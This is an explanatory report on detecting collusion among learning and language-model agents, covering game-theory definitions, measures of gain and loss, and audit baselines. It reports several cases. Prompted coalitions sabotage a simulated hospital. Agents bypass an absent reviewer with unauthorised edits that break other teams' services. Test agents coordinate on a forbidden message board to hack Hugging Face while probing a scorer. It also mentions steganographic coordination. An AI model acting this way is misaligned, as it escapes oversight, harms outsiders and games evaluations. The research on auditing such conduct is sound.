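# Detecting Collusion and Coalition Advantage Among Learning Agents

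## Agents, payoffs and coalitions

Collusion among learning agents is coordination by some of the AI systems in a shared setting that raises their own payoffs and lowers everyone else's. The systems may set prices for rival shops, bid into an electricity market or divide up work inside one company. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion between human-run firms, which agree to keep prices high so that their customers pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as the main ways in which groups of AI systems go wrong. Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, whereas colluding agents cooperate well in a setting where others need them not to.

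### How an agent learns

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about its environment and chooses actions that influence it, in pursuit of some goal. The environment might be a market, a warehouse floor or a shared calendar. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action, from what the agent has observed. A payoff is a number that measures how well the agent did. Reinforcement learning researchers call the payoff at each step a reward and the total over time a return.

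In reinforcement learning nobody tells the agent which action is right. It tries actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy toward whatever paid. Q-learning, a simple method that appears in much of the collusion research, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action. The entry estimates how much reward will follow, now and later. After each step the algorithm corrects the entry for the action just taken:

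new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 5, α is 0.1 and no later reward is expected, the new estimate is 2.3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally tries another at random to keep learning about the alternatives.

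Other agents complicate this because each is part of the environment the others are learning about. Q-learning would settle on the best reply to opponents who never changed, but *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) points out that this guarantee disappears when all the agents learn at once. A group's eventual behavior can therefore depend on where the agents started and the order in which they learned things, so an auditor cannot infer it from the payoffs alone.

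An agent built on a large language model instead reads and writes text, and it acts by calling tools, which are functions its software provides for jobs such as booking a meeting or claiming a task. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing such agents, has them exchange several rounds of messages about their plans before each one commits to an action through a tool call. An agent's goal is usually stated in words in its prompt. The agent need not calculate a payoff; the auditor calculates one afterwards from the agent's actions.

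Language-model agents also often adapt without retraining, because the record of earlier rounds goes into their next prompt. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had begun to collude under a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. Wiping their memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often failed to. Unlike a Q-learner's habits, which are in its table of estimates, some of a language-model agent's habits may be in a transcript that an auditor can read and delete.

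### A prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Agents' interests can coincide, as on a team with one shared score, or oppose each other completely, as in chess. Most real situations lie between these extremes. Game theorists call them mixed-motive games, in which the players can gain together but each can also gain by making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard small example, players A and B each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

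| A's action | B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. Defecting earns A 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B's payoffs are the same, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

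A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Checking for one means taking each player in turn, holding the others' policies fixed and looking for a better reply. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. From a lone defection, the victim can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for every player, as it is here, where each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

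An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing a different action, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In the top row, A's regret is 5 − 3 = 2. When every agent's regret is zero, as in the bottom row, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

Regret does not measure how badly an agent did, though it is easy to misread that way. The two players have the most regret in the outcome that is best for them jointly, and none when they earn 1 each. A player who cooperates while the other defects earns nothing, three points less than under mutual cooperation, but its regret is only 1. Nakamura and colleagues base their measure of a coalition's success on regret, so the difference between regret and payoff matters in practice to anyone who uses that measure.

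### Coalitions and the people outside them

A population is a complete set of interacting agents together with their environment, such as a simulated market with four sellers and their customers. A coalition is two or more agents in a population that coordinate their actions, and each of these agents is a member. An outsider is anyone else whose payoff counts, including people and firms that take no part in the game. Agents in the same population react to each other, so experimenters run and compare whole populations and count a single market with ten sellers as one observation.

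The table above omits outsiders, so it doesn't show what an auditor most needs to know, which is whether cooperation between A and B helps or harms everyone else. Suppose A and B are rival sellers, and "cooperate" means keeping the price high. Moving from mutual defection, where they undercut each other, to mutual cooperation raises the sellers' total payoff from 2 to 6 and lowers their customers' total from, say, 8 to 2. Now suppose instead that A and B are warehouse robots with exactly the same payoffs as the sellers, and "cooperate" means giving way in the aisles. Cooperation then gets customers their parcels sooner and raises their total from 8 to, say, 10.

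An externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision. It deserves as much attention as the members' own gain because it distinguishes the sellers from the robots. The outsiders may be customers, but they may also be people who trust one AI system to check or challenge another. Several proposals for making AI safe use this arrangement, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it depends on the systems not cooperating.

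A coalition can also harm outsiders without benefiting its own members, though whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues instructed some coalitions to lower the joint result regardless of the effect on their own reward. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared resources, the whole system's shortfall from its best joint result rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a normalised scale. When similar coalitions pursued their own reward, the shortfall stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without any sabotage. The experiments were small, with five random seeds each, but an auditor who tracked only the members' rewards would have mistaken the sabotage for a failed coalition.

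### Coordination with and without messages

Explicit coordination uses messages. In one *Colosseum* scenario, a group of agents divides classroom chores, and two of them have a private channel. The researchers had prompted this pair to favour its own joint reward. One proposes to the other that they keep nudging the rest toward the posters so that the pair can avoid the heavy work, and anyone with access to the log can read the plan.

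Tacit coordination arises from repeated play alone. If A and B meet repeatedly and remember past rounds, each can make its own cooperation depend on the other's. Suppose both follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. A player who sticks to the rule earns 3 every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). A player who breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Sticking to the rule earns at least as much whenever γ is one half or more. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is a more forgiving rule of the same family, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes it as a stable solution to the repeated game.

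There are many more such solutions. The folk theorem covers games that repeat forever with players who care about their average payoff. In these games, any achievable set of payoffs can result from an equilibrium if each player gets at least the amount that the others cannot stop it from getting. In the table above that amount is 1, so the repeated game has an equilibrium in which each player gets 3, another in which each gets 1, and many in between. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) connects this theorem to learning agents and finds that a wide range of outcomes can arise under a broad class of learning rules.

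Learning agents can reach a cooperative equilibrium without being instructed to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that this can happen with Q-learners that remember only the previous round. Both players begin by always defecting, but their initial estimates are optimistic: the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection is higher than the true value of endless mutual defection. As they keep defecting, the estimated value of defecting falls toward its true value until it is below the estimate for cooperating, and they switch. For a while they alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. Then the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls too, and from that point they cooperate whenever both made the same move in the previous round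 and defect otherwise. This policy is called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. The players learn it without exchanging messages, and each updates only its estimates of its own reward.

The proof has two limits that matter for an auditor. It covers only self-play, in which both players use one shared table and so switch at the same moment. Two firms that train their software separately do not share a table, so their agents need not switch together. The proof also requires that the temptation to defect not be too strong: the discount factor must exceed the extra payoff from a lone defection divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs in the table, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which no discount factor can exceed, so the theorem does not apply to this game. Pavlov punishes for only one round, in which the defector gets 1 instead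 of 3 and so loses no more than it gained by defecting. If the lone defector's payoff were 4 instead of 5, the discount factor would only have to exceed one half. The same researchers observed similar behaviour in deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, link the above-competitive outcomes that independent Q-learners reach without communication or shared design to threats of punishment. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports signs of tacit collusion among simulated power-market bidders that nobody had told to collude, but presents them as a warning rather than conclusive evidence. Developers therefore need not intend collusion for it to arise. It is enough that colluding raises the agents' payoffs and that the agents keep searching for higher payoffs.

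A group of learners can earn high payoffs without coordinating in this sense. Agents with no memory of past rounds cannot retaliate, a limitation Bertrand and colleagues note in earlier theoretical work, so any cooperation among them cannot rest on deterrence. They may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Their prices could look the same as prices sustained by deterrence, even though a defector would face no punishment.

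Explicit and tacit collusion may also be harder to tell apart among AI systems than among company directors. Hammond and colleagues observe that AI agents may communicate in ways quite unlike humans, and that their choices can become correlated through a common cause. Two agents that run on the same underlying model might reach the same plan separately. An empty message log is therefore weak evidence against collusion.

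### The auditor's questions

An auditor examining a suspiciously successful group of agents has to answer several questions in order. The first is whether the coordination is harmful. Much of it is not, and there is little point in measuring harmless coordination, such as that of robots in an aisle, as if it were a cartel. If the coordination is harmful, the second question is how much it affects members and outsiders, compared with a stated situation in which the coalition is absent. The third is who belongs to the coalition. The *Colosseum* audits take membership as known, which is reasonable for experimenters who set up the coalition themselves but rarely possible for anyone else.

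The last question is whether the coalition caused the gain, since high payoffs can have other causes. A congested power line can raise electricity prices without any coordination, and the simulated bidders sustained above-competitive outcomes particularly when network constraints were binding. Answering the question requires comparing populations in which the coalition can operate with matched populations in which it has been disabled. Researchers can't reliably disable a coalition without first knowing who is in it.

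## Telling collusion from cooperation

Hammond and colleagues find no universal definition of collusion, although the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Definitions written for AI agents keep only part of that description. Two auditors can therefore read the same log and disagree about whether the agents colluded, because one requires secrecy and the other requires only that someone lost money.

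### Three definitions

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion by comparing two joint policies, where a joint policy is a list of one policy for each agent. Call the old joint policy π and the new one π′, and write U for an agent's expected total payoff. The auditor picks a set of at least two colluders and a separate set of at least one victim. The new joint policy is weakly collusive relative to the old one if

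U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria.

The two sellers in the prisoner's dilemma show the difference between weak and strong collusion if we add their customers as a player with a payoff but no move. Going from mutual undercutting to high prices benefits both sellers and harms the customers, so the change is weakly collusive. In a single round it is not strongly collusive, because high prices are not an equilibrium. If the sellers meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds for grim trigger to work, undercutting and high prices are both equilibria, and the collusion is strong, meaning that no single participant has a reason to end it.

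The definition of weak collusion is too broad because it includes cases where agents never coordinate. If two poker players take lessons separately and then win more from a third, they meet the definition because both gain and the third loses. Strong collusion excludes this case because the players' earlier, worse play was not an equilibrium. But to establish strong collusion, an auditor must show that every agent is playing a best reply, and language-model agents may not be. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests only for weak collusion, which does not assume that agents are rational.

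Hammond and colleagues use a much shorter definition of AI collusion, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Nakamura and colleagues likewise describe collusion as arising from undesirable cooperation. Such cooperation can be between rivals who ought to compete, or between agents with compatible interests who work together on something they shouldn't do at all. It is hard to decide whose wishes count. A cartel's customers object to it, but its owners don't. Two agents that compare notes and report their operator's fraud are also cooperating in a way that somebody doesn't want.

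*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in models' internal activations and defines it by agents' actions rather than their payoffs. An outside party, such as the platform's operator, decides which actions are harmful. A group of two or more agents colludes at a given moment if all its members have communicated with each other by then, directly or through intermediaries, and the communication induces each of them to take the harmful action. In the full definition, "induces" means that removing a message would have prevented the harmful action. Checking this requires rerunning the episode without the message, which an auditor often can't do, so Rose and colleagues accept a correlation between messages and harmful actions instead.

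Rose and colleagues object to weak and strong collusion partly because both depend on utilities. They argue that a utility function brings back the intent that Foxabbott and colleagues meant to leave out, and that language models may have no coherent utilities. This objection is right if a payoff is supposed to describe what an agent wants, but much weaker if the payoff is a number the auditor calculates from results, such as profit. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* uses utilities in this second way. Their other objection, that an agent may collude in one round and be a victim in the next, holds on either reading.

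Labelling an action "harmful" doesn't show how much harm it does, so a plan that costs its victims a cent gets the same label as one that ruins them.

### The disputed criteria

Foxabbott and colleagues leave secrecy out of their definition of collusion because the victims lose as much from an open arrangement as from a hidden one. That seems right. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three strategies among market agents: tacit coordination learned from behavior, cartels negotiated in ordinary language, and collaboration hidden by steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking text. Only the third is inherently secret. An auditor can still treat secrecy as a reason to look harder, because concealment suggests that the parties expected objections, and it can deny outsiders the chance to take their business elsewhere.

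Intent is harder to dismiss. It matters for blame, and it also helps with prediction, since an agent that is aiming at a result will look for another route when the operator closes the first. But Hammond and colleagues doubt that anyone can ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, and outsiders can lose without it. They give the example of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Drivers paid the difference whether or not any person or program meant them to. (The rise does not by itself prove coordination, because software that forecasts demand better could also raise margins.)

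Rose and colleagues hold that collusion requires communication, and that agents who don't communicate are merely coordinating or cooperating. This requirement excludes the two poker players and gives an operator something to monitor or cut off. However, they count watching another agent's past actions as communication. By that definition, all sellers in a market with public prices have communicated with each other, so the requirement excludes very little there.

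Requiring communication does exclude agents that have never observed each other. Suppose two firms separately deploy copies of one model, and both copies charge a high price on the first day. Their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel, but there is no message to intercept, and removing one copy would not change what the other charges. A better requirement is that each member's behavior depends on what the others do, through any channel. Sellers who punish undercutting meet this requirement even without communicating. The two copies don't meet it on the first day, though they may later if they start reacting to each other's prices.

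If collusion is defined as breaking a rule, everyone can know the rule beforehand. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that companies typically break the law when they fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion solely as a breach, in which an agent fails to adhere to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. This definition doesn't require a victim, so a warehouse robot would be colluding if it left its assigned aisle to clear a spill that another robot reported. Rules can also be too narrow. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing legislation may not yet cover some forms of AI collusion, which would then be harmful but lawful.

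Harm to a third party separates the sellers from the warehouse robots, but ordinary competition harms people too. Suppose two delivery firms share a depot, cut their costs and lower their prices. Their customers gain and a third delivery firm loses business. Under the definition, this change is weakly collusive if an auditor picks the third firm as the victim, because the auditor can choose which losers to count and ignore everyone else. Collusion requires harm to a third party, but an auditor has to consider everyone affected before calling the result collusion.

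### Gains, losses and totals

A more workable test averages payoffs separately over members and affected outsiders, then compares each average with its value in a baseline, a stated situation without the coalition. Member gain is how much the coalition raises the members' average above the baseline, and outsider loss is how much it lowers the outsiders' average below it. Coordination counts as collusion if both are positive.

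This test differs from weak collusion in two ways. First, weak collusion requires every colluder to gain. If one member gains 4 from a plan and the other loses 1, the pair is not weakly collusive, but its member gain is 1.5. Second, if the delivery firms' customers gain more than the rival loses, the outsider loss is negative and the shared depot is not collusion. The rival still loses, so the auditor should report its loss separately.

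The signs of the two numbers and the change in everyone's total payoff distinguish the possible outcomes. A negative outsider loss means that the outsiders gained.

| Member gain | Outsider loss | Change in total payoff | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | + | Mutual benefit | Warehouse robots give way to each other and parcels arrive sooner |
| + | 0 | + | Gain at nobody's expense | Two research agents share notes instead of both reading the same files |
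| + | + | 0 | Transfer | Two poker players signal their cards and win the others' money |
| + | + | − | Collusion that wastes value | Rival sellers hold prices up and some buyers go without |
| + | + | + | Collusion with a net gain | Two factories agree to run at night and save more than the lost sleep costs their neighbours |
| 0 or − | + | − | Harm without gain | Two scheduling agents sabotage a hospital and earn nothing by it |
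| − | 0 or − | −, 0 or + | Failed collusion | Two shops raise prices and lose customers to a third that does not |

The signs describe only results, whatever the agents intended. Two shops that cut their prices to help their customers through a hard winter lose money while outsiders gain, so they fall in the same row as the failed cartel. Intent does matter in this case, because the failed cartel may try again.

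Price setting shows how much the distinction between collusion and cooperation depends on whose gains are counted. Suppose ten buyers each want one unit of a product and value it at 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 3. Each buys if the price is no higher than their value, and gains the difference. Two sellers make the product for 2 a unit and split the profit equally.

| | Both charge 4 | Both charge 8 | Change |
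|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Profit of each seller | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Buyers' total gain | 36 | 10 | −26 |
| Everyone's total | 54 | 40 | −14 |

Counting only the sellers' payoffs, the sellers have cooperated successfully and raised their joint payoff from 18 to 30. When the buyers' payoffs are included, the same two prices are collusion, with a member gain of 6 and an outsider loss of 2.6. The combined payoff of sellers and buyers falls by 14 because the sellers no longer make four units that buyers valued at more than their production cost.

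Comparing average gains and losses can mislead when there are many outsiders. The change in the total is the number of members times the average member gain, minus the number of outsiders times the average outsider loss, which here is 2 × 6 − 10 × 2.6 = −14. If the outsiders' total loss were spread over 10,000 buyers, each would lose only 0.0026. That looks trivial beside a member gain of 6, but the total would still fall by 14.

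Some researchers judge a coalition by the total alone. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, study organisations that train a shared model together while keeping their data to themselves. Members of a coalition there might pool audits, which helps everybody, or might harm the shared model. Kim and colleagues define the price of cooperation as

(welfare with the coalition − welfare in the baseline) ÷ |welfare in the baseline|

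where welfare means how well the shared model serves the population it is for. A positive value marks benign cooperation and a negative value marks harmful cooperation or collusion. If welfare instead means total payoff, the two sellers score 12/18, or about +0.67, when only they count, and −14/54, or about −0.26, when the buyers count too.

However, a single total can hide harm to outsiders. If a coalition gains 10 and outsiders lose 4, the price of cooperation is positive and the coalition would look benign. Reporting member gain and outsider loss side by side makes the harm visible.

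In Kim and colleagues' model, an operator sets the strength of sanctions, and each participant's payoff falls by that strength times its exposure to detection. Sanctions deter harmful gaming of the performance metric at one strength and benign cooperation at another. They claim that the strength needed to deter gaming never exceeds the strength that deters cooperation, but their assumptions do not guarantee it. Suppose gaming earns 10, membership of a benign coalition earns 1, and each adds one unit of exposure. Sanctions must then reach 10 to stop the gaming, but they end the cooperation at 1. The operator then cannot rely on heavier penalties and has to make its audits better at distinguishing gaming from cooperation.

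### When helpful agents skip the reviewer

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein gave pairs of language-model agents separate coding tasks in a shared repository. Each agent could edit only the files it owned, and had to ask a reviewer for any change to the other agent's files. The reviewer approved only changes that did not harm absent teams whose services used the same files. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer became unavailable. One agent was then stuck, and the other could help by making an unreviewed edit to its own file, which the researchers call a favour. Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward. Only one agent ever needed help, so the helper could not expect a favour in return.

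Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of the runs. In a second benchmark, built from real open-source repositories, they did so in 95%. In about half of the favours in the first benchmark, the helper volunteered by acting on a request addressed to the reviewer. Helping had almost no downside for the helpers, who still passed 98.2% of the hidden tests on their own work.

The absent teams did less well. On tasks where the obvious edit would break an absent team's service, 43.7% of completed favours broke it, even though a safe edit was always available. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 25% and 75% for the other three models.

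A safe favour breaks a rule but harms nobody, so it is a failure of oversight but not collusion. A harmful favour is harder to classify. It is not weakly collusive, because the helper gains nothing. But it raises the pair's average payoff and lowers the absent team's, so it counts as collusion under the test of member gain and outsider loss, even though neither agent plotted against anyone and by default neither could see the damage. It seems better to accept this result than to add an intent requirement that would exclude such favours, because the absent team's service is broken either way. The lack of intent matters more for choosing a remedy.

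The remedies that Choudhury and colleagues tried support this, though they tested them on one model with 20 runs per condition. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer ended direct requests between them, but favours still occurred on 61% of tasks, down from 86%, and the share that did harm hardly changed. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended all favours, including the safe ones. On tasks where the obvious edit was harmful, showing agents which earlier edits had broken another team's tests cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%. Agents that mean well can use such information to help more safely, but a cartel would learn nothing new from it, because it already knows that its customers are paying more.

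### A victim outside the game

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on a shared message board without authorisation. According to METR's figures, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents used the board, although all of them were supposed to be isolated, and 700 took part in the attack. By METR's reconstruction, the agents wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

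The agents communicated, broke the rules of their test and harmed a third party, so any useful definition of collusion should cover the case. The definition of weak collusion doesn't cover it as the evaluation was set up, because it requires victims to be players in the game and Hugging Face was not one. Rose and colleagues use the incident to make this point, observing that no agent was worse off and that what mattered was the harm to Hugging Face, as OpenAI and Hugging Face would define it.

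Auditors can repair the definition by adding players to the game that have a payoff but take no actions. Choudhury and colleagues did this for their absent teams, and an auditor could do the same for Hugging Face. Rose and colleagues doubt that the agents were better off in any sense beyond the goals OpenAI had set for the test. If the agents' test scores rose, the attack was collusion by the criterion that members gain and outsiders lose. Otherwise it was not collusion by that criterion, though it was no less harmful to Hugging Face.

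| Definition | Safe favour | Harmful favour | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak collusion | No | No | Only if Hugging Face joins the game and every colluder's payoff rose |
| Unwanted cooperation | Yes, if the operator's wishes count | Yes | Yes |
| Communication plus harmful action | Depends on the operator's labels | Depends on the operator's labels | Yes |
| Departure from an assigned role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
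| Positive member gain and outsider loss | No | Yes | Only if the agents' average payoff rose |

The incident also shows a limit of the table of signs. The agents' payoffs are test scores and the victim's losses are staff time and money, so they can't be added into a meaningful total. An auditor can still report the sign and size of each side's gain or loss in its own units. The agents' average payoff also depends on whether one counts the roughly 500 agents that used the board but did not join the attack as members of the coalition.

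### What to write down first

Before looking at any results, an auditor should write down whose payoffs count, over what period and against which baseline. Each choice can reverse the verdict, so an auditor who sees the results first can make the choices that give the verdict they want. The payoffs counted should include those of parties outside the game, such as buyers, absent teams and companies that an agent can reach over a network.

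The period matters because coalitions can give up profit early to earn more later. Suppose the two sellers would normally charge 4, but agree to charge 2 for one month to discourage a newcomer and 8 in every month after that. The figures below leave out the newcomer.

| Audit ends after | Sellers' total change | Buyers' total change | Apparent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −18 | +19 | Failed collusion, or generosity |
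| 2 months | −6 | −7 | Harm without gain |
| 3 months | +6 | −33 | Collusion |

The baseline matters just as much. Compared with a price of 4, charging 8 is collusion. But suppose human managers charged 9 before the firms installed pricing software. Compared with 9, a price of 8 earns each seller 1 more and leaves the buyers 4 better off in total, so it seems to benefit both sides. The old price is a poor baseline if the managers were colluding too. A competitive price avoids that problem, but an auditor has to estimate it.

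The most informative baseline removes the coordination and keeps everything else the same. Choudhury and colleagues could get very close to this when testing whether a favour had done harm. They undid only that favour in the repository and checked whether the absent team's tests passed again. In a market, sellers react to each other's prices, so the auditor has to rerun the whole population instead.

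## Measuring what a coalition gains and what outsiders lose

Suppose an auditor knows which agents belong to a coalition and has everyone's payoffs from two situations, one with the coalition and one without it. With m members and n outsiders, four numbers summarise the coalition's effect:

member gain = members' average with the coalition − members' average in the baseline

outsider loss = outsiders' average in the baseline − outsiders' average with the coalition

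change in total payoff = m × member gain − n × outsider loss

payoff gap = members' average with the coalition − outsiders' average with the coalition

Only the payoff gap needs no baseline, so an auditor can calculate it from the log of a single run. It is also the easiest of the four to misread, because the definitions imply that

payoff gap = member gain + outsider loss + payoff gap in the baseline.

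A large gap can therefore come from members doing better, from outsiders doing worse, or from a difference that existed before anyone coordinated.

### Six agents, four cases

Six agents earn 10 each without a coalition, for a total of 60. Two of them then collude and earn 13 each, while the other four drop to 8 each. The pair gains 6 together and the others lose 8, so the total falls to 58. The table compares this case with three others that also show a payoff gap.

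| Case | Members, without → with | Outsiders, without → with | Member gain | Outsider loss | Change in total | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 10 → 13 | 10 → 8 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| Benign synergy | 10 → 13 | 10 → 10 | 3 | 0 | +6 | 3 |
| A gap with no gain | 10 → 10 | 10 → 6 | 0 | 4 | −16 | 4 |
| A gap with no effect | 12 → 12 | 10 → 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the benign case, the pair might share notes and finish sooner. Its members earn the same as the colluding members, so an auditor who tracked only members' payoffs could not tell the two cases apart. In the last row, the members are more able. They earn 12 whether or not they coordinate, and breaking up the coalition would change nothing.

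The third row has a smaller payoff gap than the collusion case but eight times the total loss. This case isn't collusion by the working definition, because the members gain nothing. The pair may have sabotaged the other four agents, or a server outage may have hit only those four. An auditor can tell these explanations apart only with a baseline that includes the outage.

### Which situation counts as "without the coalition"

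Four auditors could each choose a different baseline for the colluding pair in the earlier example, where members' payoffs are 13 and outsiders' are 8. The baseline payoffs below are invented. One baseline is the cooperative optimum, where all six agents maximize their total payoff. Another removes the private channel, though the pair still coordinates somewhat in public. A third is the period before the coalition formed, when less work was available.

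| Baseline | Members in baseline | Outsiders in baseline | Member gain | Outsider loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Cooperative optimum | 14 | 14 | −1 | 6 | −26 |
| Same system, no private channel | 12 | 9 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Period before the coalition | 9 | 7 | 4 | −1 | +12 |

The agents' behavior is the same in every row, but the conclusion depends on the baseline. Compared with the equilibrium, the pair has colluded. Compared with the optimum, it has hurt everyone, including itself. Compared with play without the private channel, the collusion looks milder, and compared with the earlier period, the pair seems to have helped everyone.

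**Equilibrium play** suits markets, where rivals are supposed to pursue their own interests. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. One buyer arrives each round and values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers can earn more in total by charging about 0.60 and 0.66. Under these assumptions, the higher prices raise the average profit per seller from 0.137 to 0.146 each round and lower the buyer's expected gain from 0.191 to 0.121. The member gain is therefore 0.009 per seller, and the outsider loss is 0.070, nearly four times the two sellers' combined gain.

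The cooperative optimum would be a poor baseline for the same market. The sellers and buyer have the highest total payoff when each seller charges its cost, which leaves the sellers no profit and the buyer an expected gain of 0.522. Measured against that baseline, sellers who compete normally at prices of 0.50 and 0.55 have a member gain of 0.137 and an outsider loss of 0.33, so ordinary competition would count as collusion. Studies of pricing algorithms therefore often rescale profit so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level of a perfect cartel.

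An auditor who uses an equilibrium as the baseline has to specify which one, because a repeated game can have many. The usual choice is the equilibrium of a single round. The auditor also needs a model of the game, and learning agents may never settle into equilibrium even when nobody colludes.

**The cooperative optimum** fits a team that is supposed to share one goal, because comparing the team's result with it shows how much of the achievable result the team failed to deliver. But this comparison attributes the whole shortfall to the coalition, including any part caused by mistakes the agents would have made anyway.

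In one traffic case, whether a coalition appears good for society depends on which of the two baselines is used. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) describes a ratio for each baseline. The price of collusion is the worst total equilibrium cost after coalitions form, divided by the worst without them. The price of anarchy is the worst total equilibrium cost divided by the lowest achievable total cost.

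Suppose all the drivers in a town can take either a wide road that always takes an hour or a narrow road whose travel time, in hours, equals the share of drivers on it. If each driver chooses separately, everyone takes the narrow road and the trip takes an hour. A planner would split them evenly, for an average of 0.75 hours. Suppose half the drivers form a coalition, such as a delivery fleet, that minimises its own total travel time. It sends half its vehicles down the wide road, which leaves three quarters of all drivers on the narrow one. Coalition members then average 0.875 hours, outsiders 0.75 and the town as a whole 0.8125.

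The coalition has cut the town's cost by about 19% from equilibrium, but the cost is still about 8% above the optimum. An auditor who compared it only with the optimum might blame the coalition for a problem that it had reduced. A single total also doesn't show that the outsiders gain twice as much as the members. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (2012) avoids this by defining separate average costs for individual drivers, each coalition and society.

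**The same system without a private channel** is the easiest baseline to create in an experiment, since the researcher controls who can talk to whom. Comparing against it measures the effect of the channel, which may differ from the effect of the coalition. If members still coordinate in public or through their actions, the comparison underestimates the coalition's effect. It also counts any benefit from harmless planning over the channel as a benefit of collusion.

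**The period before the coalition formed** is often the only baseline available to an auditor of a deployed system, but other things change in the meantime. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* deals with this by combining two comparisons. The researchers ran sequences of 50 games of a bluffing card game and offered secret tools at game 20. For members and the other players separately, they measured how payoffs changed after the tools became active, then compared that with the change over the same games in sequences without tools. Suppose members' payoffs rise from 10 to 13 after the tools arrive, while the same players' payoffs rise from 10 to 11 over the same games without tools. The before-and-after gain is 3, but 1 of that would have happened anyway, so the member gain is 2.

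When an auditor can't rerun the same population with only the coordination disabled, it helps to report results under two imperfect baselines. If outsiders lose under both, the finding is much harder to dismiss.

### How Colosseum scores a coalition

Nakamura and colleagues built *Colosseum* for teams that are supposed to cooperate, and they combine several baselines in one audit. They write each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some decisions, such as which time slot to accept, and each decision has a finite list of options. The joint reward is a sum of local rewards, each of which depends on only a few decisions:

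F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where x is the complete list of everyone's decisions. Because the joint reward breaks down into parts, the auditor can credit each agent with a share rᵢ(x) and quickly recalculate the result if one agent had chosen differently.

They use three tasks:

- In the ticket task, each agent in a software team picks one job, such as implementing or testing a feature. Jobs differ in effort, priority and required skills, and each agent has private information about its own skills and available hours. Two agents who pick the same job cause a clash.
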